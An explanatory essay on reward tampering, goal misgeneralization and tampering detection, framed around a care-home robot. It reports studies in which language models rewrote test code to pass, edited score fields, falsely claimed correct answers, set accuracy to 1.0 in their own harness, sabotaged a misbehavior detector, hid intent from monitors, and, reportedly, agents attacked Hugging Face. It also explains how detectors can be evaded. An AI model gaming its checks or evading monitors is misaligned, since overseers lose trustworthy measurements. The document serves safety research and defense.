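*Q-learning* and *policy gradient* are two common training algorithms. The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes crossed the threshold without any incentive to tamper. Much of the improvement came before decoupling, when the agents started to learn from approval one step at a time. They then had no reason to travel toward a block in order to profit from it later, but they still tampered if they met one on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced this opportunistic tampering. (An agent that lost points whenever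 a detector caught it tampered in 84% of episodes.)

The approval in this experiment came from a network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true reward. A nurse giving approval would have to judge which actions help residents over the following months, often including actions the robot never takes.

*MONA* (2025) also relies on a short horizon, rewarding an agent for immediate results plus an overseer's judgment of how the action will affect the future. In the earlier calculation, training favored tampering only because it credited the month of preparation with the reward of later months. MONA removes that credit unless the overseer sees some merit in the preparation. It does not stop single-step exploits. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes one of MONA's test environments as a clean analogue of sensor tampering, because an agent there can block a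 camera and then score twice.

All these designs concern what training rewards, so none of them rules out goal misgeneralization. Everitt and colleagues set that problem aside, and Uesato and colleagues leave it for future work.

### Language models and their own tests

Automatic tests usually provide the measurement for a language model that writes programs. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) studied reward tampering by such models, and later work cites it for models that modified the code behind their own reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers let a model write to the software that evaluated it. The model replaced the checks in the test function with commands that only printed text, so wrong solutions earned high scores. Because the researchers gave the model this access deliberately, the experiment provides little evidence about how often a model would find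 the same opportunity in ordinary work.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study of how such exploits develop during training, which the team presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. The study used four environments with deliberate flaws. In one, the model submitted programs in a file that also contained a score field, and it learned to change the score. In another, the model graded its own answers, and when audits were infrequent, it learned to claim that its answers were correct whether or not they were.

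The models learned these exploits without being told to cheat, sometimes while also improving at the intended task. Learning one exploit generally helped a model with others, and a model trained to imitate a cheating one also cheated more. IBM's account gives no rates, so it does not show how strong these effects were.

IBM distinguishes flaws in the environment from flaws in the reward function. For the altered score field, this distinction is about where the designers should fix the problem. The training signal was misspecified either way, because it rewarded the model for changing its score.

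### When cheating spreads to other behavior

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about manipulating its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehavior.

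Further training on human feedback only partly helped. The model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work, so a chat-based test would have missed the problem.

Anthropic then changed the instructions that the model saw during training. Strict warnings against cheating led to more misbehavior in other situations, while instructions that permitted cheating greatly reduced it. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule may learn to break rules generally, which is less likely if the cheating was permitted. Researchers call giving this permission *inoculation prompting*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses it when training its Claude models, to limit the effects of cheating that goes undetected.

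Two attempts to repeat the result outside Anthropic reached different conclusions about whether permission helps. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, which prevents the measurement, or by writing in the expected answers, which exploits tests that still run. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on evaluations that included opportunities for blackmail and for framing a colleague. When the prompt gave permission to cheat, the model still learned to cheat but scored about the same on these evaluations as models that had never learned to. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tried.

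Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the permission before this training began. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke favorably of cheating and defended that view in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the model trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated view of cheating therefore poorly predicted how it would generalize from learning to cheat.

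Permission solves only part of the problem for a harm-prevention system. If the managers told the robot during training that it could move the mats, it might not go on to lie to the nurses or sabotage other equipment, but it would still learn to move the mats, and residents would still fall.

### Agents that rewrite their own test software

A *self-improving agent* can include the code that measures its performance in the software it modifies. A language model proposes changes to its *harness*, the software that runs it on tasks, scores the results and stores them. The system tests each new version and keeps it if the recorded results are good enough. It can therefore keep an edit that inflates the score for the same reason it keeps one that improves the work, even if nothing in the system seeks reward.

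Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined published runs of four such systems and of ScientistOne, an automated research system that modifies its workspace but not its harness. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to inspect every round of changes. One harness change contained mostly harmless edits, but two of its lines replaced the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it.

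| System | Rounds in which the auditor found tampering |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

Wang and colleagues include inflated scores, missing records, results attributed to the wrong version and access to forbidden data in these rates, regardless of intent or whether the change helped the agent. About half of AFlow's findings concerned the source of a result.

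The auditor also made mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would flag a round of ten harmless edits about 48% of the time. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the planted harmless edits were in the same places as the tampering and appeared to serve the same purpose. The tampering rates suggest that the problem occurs in several systems, but they are not precise estimates of its frequency.

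In HyperAgents and DGM, some flagged edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the final best agents after 80 to 100 rounds. Those agents had an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. If the early findings are genuine, every later comparison in these runs may have relied on faulty measurements.

Outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and their main aim seemed to be to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

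### From test files to floor sensors

The incentive analysis applies to a care home because it depends only on what the robot can influence. The measured rates of tampering are harder to apply there because most come from programming tasks, where the tests may be in a file next to the one the model is editing and take seconds to change. A robot has to cross a room to cover a sensor, and a member of staff may see it.

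Several experiments also made honest work unrewarding. A correct program could not pass Jose and Stastny's incorrect tests, so the model had to exploit the tests or fail. A robot that can prevent falls can earn reward by preventing them, without tampering with the measurements.

Researchers can also check a program against a second set of tests. A care home can't rerun a night to check its sensors, so it may never learn that a covered sensor missed a fall unless someone recorded the fall independently. These studies include physical tampering only as simulated blocks, cameras and sensor faults, and no one could get hurt in them.

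The home can remove one of the extra paths fairly easily by keeping the log and the scoring program on a computer that the robot cannot write to. It cannot isolate the floor sensors as completely, because the robot has to work on the same floor. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they look for designs that give the agent no incentive to tamper.

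Decoupled approval could help prevent tampering with the sensors even if the nurse does not understand how they work. For example, the robot might ask whether it should leave a wet towel on the floor of an empty room. The nurse may not know that the water would disable a sensor, but she has no reason to approve.

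## Finding out which goal was learned and training against the proxy

Removing the incentive to tamper does not show what a robot has already learned to pursue. The care home's managers can investigate this by putting the robot in situations where the target and the proxy require different actions, or by examining its internal computation. They can also retrain it in situations where pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the target.

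### A fall on a silent sensor

Suppose the managers borrow an empty ward and hire stunt performers who know how to fall safely. They unplug the floor sensors in half of the ward and let the robot walk around there first, so that it can learn that those sensors don't register anything. Then a performer stumbles there in view of the robot's camera. A robot that pursues fewer falls should steady her, but one that pursues fewer alarms has nothing to gain by doing so. To test the opposite case, the managers balance a heavy laundry bag above a working sensor, where its fall would set off an alarm without hurting anyone.

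| Situation | Robot that pursues fewer falls | Robot that pursues fewer alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Performer stumbles on a working sensor | Steadies her | Steadies her |
| Performer stumbles on a silent sensor | Steadies her | Carries on with its round |
| Laundry bag slips above a working sensor | Ignores it | Catches it |

The first row tests whether the robot can steady someone. If it can't, its failure with the silent sensor may come from a lack of skill. The walk beforehand matters because a robot that mistook the silent sensor for a working one would steady the performer under either goal.

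One successful trial is weak evidence. If the robot neglects people on silent sensors with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were above 14%, the robot would have less than a 5% chance of passing twenty trials in a row. But a robot that neglects one person in ten would still pass all twenty about 12% of the time.

Passing the test is also evidence only that the robot did not learn the goal "fewer alarms". A robot that habitually offers an arm to anyone who stumbles would pass too, as would one that pursued a high score and worked out that the testers were watching.

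### Reading a policy in a lava maze

People can read a policy that is simple enough and use what they find to decide how to test it. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained agents whose policy is a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In one task, an agent had to cross a small room to a goal without stepping into lava. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved.

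The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree contained no rule for finding the goal or getting around lava. The agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which in this room meant following the wall, and not to step into lava. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural network agents failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted their failure by reading their parameters. After retraining with the goal and lava in random places, the tree agent solved the randomized rooms, and its new tree included rules for recognizing the goal and walking to it.

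Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization, although an agent that gets stuck is not pursuing any goal very competently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish a shortcut policy from a shortcut reward function, and "follow the wall" seems closer to a shortcut policy. The method would be useful in either case, because the tree revealed the problem before anyone had built a test for it.

The trees were small enough to read, averaging about 50 nodes on five standard control tasks. Another approach is to train a neural network and then copy its behavior into a tree, but the copy can behave differently. In Marton's experiments, the rewards of the original networks and their copies differed by 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations, so a person reading the copy might learn little about the network. Training the tree directly avoids this problem because the tree being read is the policy itself. But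 trees handle images and text poorly, so a robot that relies on a camera could not easily use one as its whole policy.

### Proxies nobody thought of

A test can reveal only the proxies that its designer thought of. Suppose ten features accompanied every fall in training, such as an alarm, a thud, a pale floor and a nurse on duty. Testing each feature separately takes ten tests and testing every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but neither set covers a feature that the designer hasn't noticed.

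Software can suggest candidate shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, searches for them in two steps. The first looks in the training data for an attribute A that is associated with a label Y, so that P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). The second checks whether the trained classifier relies on A. The first step also picks up legitimate clues, such as an unsteady walk, which a good predictor of falls should use, so a person still has to decide which attributes are shortcuts.

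In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee and colleagues train a set of classifiers that all fit the training data but give different answers on new, unlabeled examples. One classifier might respond to falls and another to alarms, even if nobody had thought of alarms as a proxy. A person then labels a few of the new examples to find out which classifier is right.

The number of labels this takes depends on how much the classifiers differ. If there are N classifiers and the error rates of the best two differ by Δ, then

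> m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. For two classifiers and a probability of 95%, that means 36 labels if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points, but 877 if they differ by 10.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on cases where the shortcut predicts the training label perfectly, as it does for the robot in the building with screwed-down sensors. Its method too learns several concepts from the same data and looks for inputs on which they disagree.

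Both methods need new examples in which the target and the proxy diverge. A thousand hours of video from buildings with fixed sensors would contain hardly any. Someone must also be able to label these examples correctly, which a nurse can't do for a fall behind a closed bathroom door.

### Real and fake positives

Researchers have also tried to detect tampering when nobody can label the difficult cases. Much of this work starts from the datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023). In the paper's setup, developers have several imperfect measurements of the same outcome.

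In the care home, these could be the floor sensors, the staff's reports and a check for bruises every morning. Suppose that during the first month a nurse also watches everything on video and confirms that all three records are right. The nights of that month are *trusted* data, and later nights, without the nurse, are *untrusted*. An untrusted night with three clear records is a *real positive* if nobody fell, and a *fake positive* if somebody fell and the records are clear because the robot tampered with them.

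A detector gives each untrusted night a score and should score the real positives higher. Roger and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake one. They train the detector without true labels for untrusted data, using those labels only for the final evaluation and to train a comparison model that estimates how well a detector could do.

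They made four datasets.

| Dataset | What the model reads | The truth | The measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber change a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Shine, hardness and the printed list of contents | The robber takes the diamond, a hard rock replaces it, and altered code prints "Diamond" |
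| Generated stories | A story about an AI with a profit target | Whether the company's bank account really holds the money | The bank's website, a call to the bank and its transactions | The AI builds a false website and forges transactions |
| Text properties | A text and a list of conditional edits | Whether the text meets the last condition | Three features of the edited text, such as a film reference | Edits triggered by other conditions add similar features |
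| Function correctness | A program, its description and its tests | Whether the program is correct | The result of each test | A function that should add x and y returns 2x, but the tests only try 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements in each dataset. Like the predictor in the story of the guarded diamond, a model that predicts what the vault will print may have to work out whether the diamond is still inside. The detection techniques search the model's activations for that information.

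### How the detectors work

*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses failed tampering attempts. Suppose the robot muffles the floor sensors but a resident has a bruise the next morning. The records contradict each other, so something has probably gone wrong. Developers train a probe on the model's activations to distinguish such nights from trusted ones. They then apply it to nights when every record is clear, hoping that successful tampering produces activations similar to those from failed tampering.

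*Probing after concept erasure* removes information about how the records look, so a probe has to use something else. As a simplified example, suppose the activations are two numbers. The first, m, is 1 if all the records are clear and 0 otherwise. The second, y, is 1 if nobody fell and 0 otherwise. On trusted nights m and y are always equal, so a probe trained on those nights could rely on either.

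Now suppose that 80% of the untrusted nights with clear records are real positives and 20% are fake, and that m and y are both 0 on every other untrusted night. The average of (m, y) is (1, 0.8) for nights with clear records and (0, 0) for the others. Removing all information along the line between these averages leaves only y − 0.8m.

| Night | m | y | y − 0.8m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear records, nobody fell | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
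| Clear records, somebody fell | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Records show a fall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained on the trusted nights, which include only the first and third rows, learns that safe nights have higher values. It then gives fake positives the lowest score, although its training data contained none. In this example, the difference between the two kinds of trusted night equals the share of fakes, 0.2, so the technique should work better when fakes are common. On the diamond data, it overtook the other probes when there were many fake positives relative to real ones.

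*Exclusion fine-tuning* changes how the whole model is trained. The model still learns to predict each record separately on every night. It also learns to predict whether all the records will be clear, but this part of the training leaves out untrusted nights with clear records. The model therefore never sees a fake positive as an example of "all clear", and its overall prediction may still depend on whether somebody fell. This explanation is doubtful, however, because Roger and colleagues found that a simpler version, without the separate predictions on all untrusted data, did about as well on the diamond data, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.89.

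Another technique, *dirtiness probing*, trains a probe to distinguish trusted nights from untrusted ones, using only nights with clear records. Its developers hoped that fake positives would look less like trusted nights than real positives do.

### Results on the four datasets

The techniques worked best on the diamond data, where probing for evidence of tampering had an AUC of 0.93 and dirtiness probing had 0.91. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion and summary table that the best techniques nearly match a probe trained on the true labels, but in their results section they write that none comes close.

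On the generated stories, a probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect. Probing for evidence of tampering did better than the other techniques but fell far short of that probe. A simple probe trained only on trusted stories did worse than guessing because it tended to score fake positives higher than real ones. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering again beat the simple methods but did not come close to a probe trained on the true labels. On function correctness, none of the special techniques beat the simple methods.

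Failed tampering may explain part of the difference. In the vault and the stories, contradictory measurements are strong evidence that somebody interfered. But a program that passes four tests and fails one is usually just wrong, and in the text dataset measurements can disagree by chance. The model was also worse at predicting individual test results in the function dataset (AUC 0.77) than the vault's measurements (AUC 0.97).

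A high AUC is not enough to make a detector useful, because the managers also have to choose a score below which they investigate. For two probes on the diamond data, Roger and colleagues modeled the scores as a mixture of two bell curves and chose thresholds meant to miss 5% of the fakes. The probes missed 3.8% and 3.5%.

False alarms would be a larger problem if tampering were rare. Suppose a care home has clear records for 1,000 nights, 10 of them fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fake records but wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. It flags 9 fake records and 99 genuine ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are correct. That might be acceptable if checking a warning took five minutes, but not if it meant examining every resident for fractures.

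The approach also needs several measurements that are reliable unless somebody tampers with them. Roger and colleagues think developers can arrange this for many tasks with concrete, short-term results, such as running a power plant. A reader of the online post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objected that this is impossible for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. The method suits falls fairly well, because they cause noise, pressure and bruises, but it doesn't suit the gradual weakening of residents who no longer walk.

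### Looking for unusual computation

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* drops the requirement for several measurements. A detector learns what a model's internal computation looks like on trusted examples, then flags new examples where the computation looks different. Developers don't need to know what kind of misbehavior to expect.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models they had trained to behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models were trained to answer correctly if the name was associated with a character called Alice, and to use a faulty rule if it was associated with Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names and then had to pick out the Bob-like answers to hard questions.

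An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking that the prompt didn't contain "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training data. In all but one dataset, detection got worse or did not improve, so the earlier scores had probably depended partly on this shortcut.

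The best detector had an average AUC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. In both cases, the detector could also learn from the unlabeled test examples. Detectors did somewhat worse without those examples, a setting in which they would have to catch misbehavior the first time it occurred. Detection was generally easiest on arithmetic, and on several other datasets it was close to guessing for the Llama model. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that the methods may suit low-stakes uses but are not yet ready for high-stakes ones.

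The trusted data may contain mistakes too. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this with an image classifier that had a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular pattern. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same pattern, one detector's AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 and another's from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different hidden pattern hardly affected the result. By analogy, a home whose nurse overlooked a few nights of tampering could still train a useful detector, but it would be less accurate on the kind of tampering she overlooked. The experiment used patterns planted in small images, so its figures don't transfer to a care home.

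Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into simpler features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that they have helped find simple shortcuts and mislabeled training data but often fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Breaking the connection in training

If the managers already suspect a proxy, they can train the robot in situations where that proxy fails. This largely corrected the agent in CoinRun, and randomizing the room corrected Marton's lava agent. The managers could similarly train the robot for a period with loose mats, during which a nurse counts falls on video.

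Adding varied data in the hope of breaking an unknown connection is less reliable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* warns that even large and diverse datasets can preserve misleading patterns if unobserved causes produce them. Removing a feature altogether can also do damage, because the robot needs to detect alarms, which sometimes indicate where a resident has fallen. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method intended to remove the misleading connection while keeping the underlying information, and reports better results than earlier methods on real training tasks.

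A language model could help the managers think of situations to add. They might give it a description of the robot's training and behavior and ask which other goals would explain them. They might also have it propose situations, such as loose mats, thick rugs or a room without sensors, and judge the robot's conduct in them. But its judgments would become part of the training signal, along with any shortcuts the model itself had learned.

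As Abdel Sadek and colleagues note, other researchers have studied agents that recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. Such a robot could call a nurse the first time it encountered a loose mat. This works only if the robot notices that the mat matters, and a robot that pursues fewer alarms may treat the mat as just another way to reduce them.

### Choosing the situations with the most regret

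Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an algorithm find the revealing situations. Instead of maximizing average reward, which barely penalizes a proxy that rarely fails, their method minimizes the worst case of *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy in the same situation:

> regret(π, θ) = best achievable reward in θ − reward of π in θ

Here π is the policy and θ is the situation. During training, an *adversary*, another part of the training algorithm, picks situations where the current policy has high regret, and the policy learns to do better in them.

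The choice of regret rather than total harm is important. Suppose the adversary can choose among three kinds of month.

| Kind of month | Falls if the robot steadies residents | Falls if it moves mats whenever it can | Regret of moving mats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sensors | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Loose mats | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Fixed sensors, very frail residents | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An adversary that maximizes regret chooses the loose mats, even if they occur in only two months out of a thousand. If it maximized falls instead, it would always choose the frail residents, where both policies do equally well, and the robot would never learn to leave the mats alone.

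Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its expected reward under the true goal is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the situations available to the adversary. The proof assumes the policy can observe which situation it is in. If it can't, a slightly weaker guarantee holds.

The researchers then compared standard and regret-based training in three grid games. In two of them, a mouse might learn to go to a corner or a dish instead of to the cheese. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy.

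| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed | Result of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version generalized correctly with 1%, and some with less |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Generalized correctly at shares where standard training failed |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | The best version did well at every positive share tested, but another did worse than standard training |

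The most robust version could edit levels as well as replay them, and it used the exact maximum achievable reward. It generalized well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. With no distinguishing levels, it could succeed only by creating some through its edits. For example, an adversary that could change only the wallpaper in the fixed-sensor building would never produce a loose mat.

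The best achievable reward is usually unknown, so a common substitute is the best result any policy has achieved so far in the same level. In keys and chests, agents rarely did well by chance in the distinguishing levels, so this substitute was too low and the adversary's regret estimates were wrong. The same could happen in the care home. If no version of the robot has prevented falls in a home with loose mats, ten falls a month will look like the best achievable result, and the estimated regret will be zero.

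Regret-based training also needs a reliable reward for the true goal in every situation the adversary finds. Suppose the managers still rewarded the robot for fewer alarms. With loose mats, steadying residents leads to 3.6 alarms a month and moving the mats leads to one. A robot that steadies residents would have a regret of 2.6, so the adversary would pick months with loose mats and teach it to move them. The method therefore addresses goal misgeneralization but can worsen the effects of a misspecified reward.

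Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a better learner should also be a better adversary. So far the evidence comes from small mazes, which a program can generate in any number. A care home can't build a thousand real homes for its robot to train in, so the robot would have to train in a simulator, and the adversary could find only the loose mats, rugs and bathroom doors included in it.

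### When a detector becomes the target

Once developers have a detector, they may want to train the system not to set it off, as Roger and colleagues suggest doing with tampering detection. But training then rewards clear records together with a good score from the detector. The robot can get both by stopping its tampering or by tampering in a way that the detector misses.

Suppose the robot could learn any of 100 ways of tampering, and the detector caught 95 of them when the managers first tested it. A penalty for being caught removes the incentive to use those 95. If the robot still learns one of the other five, the detector will catch none of its tampering. The detector's warnings will stop, just as they would if the robot had become honest.

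Roger and colleagues did not test this. Their datasets were fixed, and no model had any incentive to evade the detectors. Two results described earlier suggest the concern is realistic. Penalizing detected tampering did not reduce it in the simulation with movable blocks, and penalizing incriminating reasoning taught OpenAI's model to hide its intention to cheat.

A detector can be a poor proxy even before anyone trains against it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accurate probes often rely heavily on features that predict a concept but aren't causally necessary for it. If a tampering probe mainly responds to the robot carrying a rug, training against it will teach the robot to tamper using a blanket instead.

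Another weakness of probing for evidence of tampering is that the probe learns from failed attempts. A robot that loses points for contradictory records will produce fewer of them, which leaves less data for updating the probe. Roger and colleagues propose that people could stage partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the system to tamper in a safer environment. The probe would then learn from examples that might differ from what the robot itself would do.

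With both tests and regret-based training, the robot may learn to score well without learning the intended goal. If the managers retrain it until it steadies every performer on a silent sensor, it may learn to recognize performers. If they train it in the situations with the most regret, its reward there depends on what the nurse counts, so it could learn to affect her count.

The usual reply is to train against one detector and hold out another solely for checking the finished system, so that training never rewards the system for evading the second one. This helps most if the two detectors miss different tampering methods. If the held-out detector independently catches 95% of tampering methods, it should catch most of the five that the first one missed. If it was built from the same activations and the same trusted nights, it may miss all five. Johnston and colleagues found that when one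 detector did well on a dataset, others typically did too, which suggests that different methods often depend on the same information. A monthly examination by an outside doctor would be more independent than a second probe.

Holding a detector out of training also means giving up its help there. Suppose the doctor finds hidden injuries in a home where the log shows none. Her findings are the managers' best evidence of the robot's mistakes, but if the managers add those findings to the reward, they need another independent check.

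Even discarding robots that fail the check selects somewhat for robots that fool it. Suppose training produces an honest robot 50% of the time, a tampering robot that the check catches 45% of the time, and a tampering robot that it misses 5% of the time. If the managers keep training new robots until one passes, the chance that they accept a tampering robot is 5/55, or about 9%. If only 5% of robots were honest and another 5% were tampering robots that the check missed, half of the robots that passed would be tampering. The managers therefore need to count the robots that failed before one passed, because a long run of failures makes the final pass much weaker evidence of honesty.
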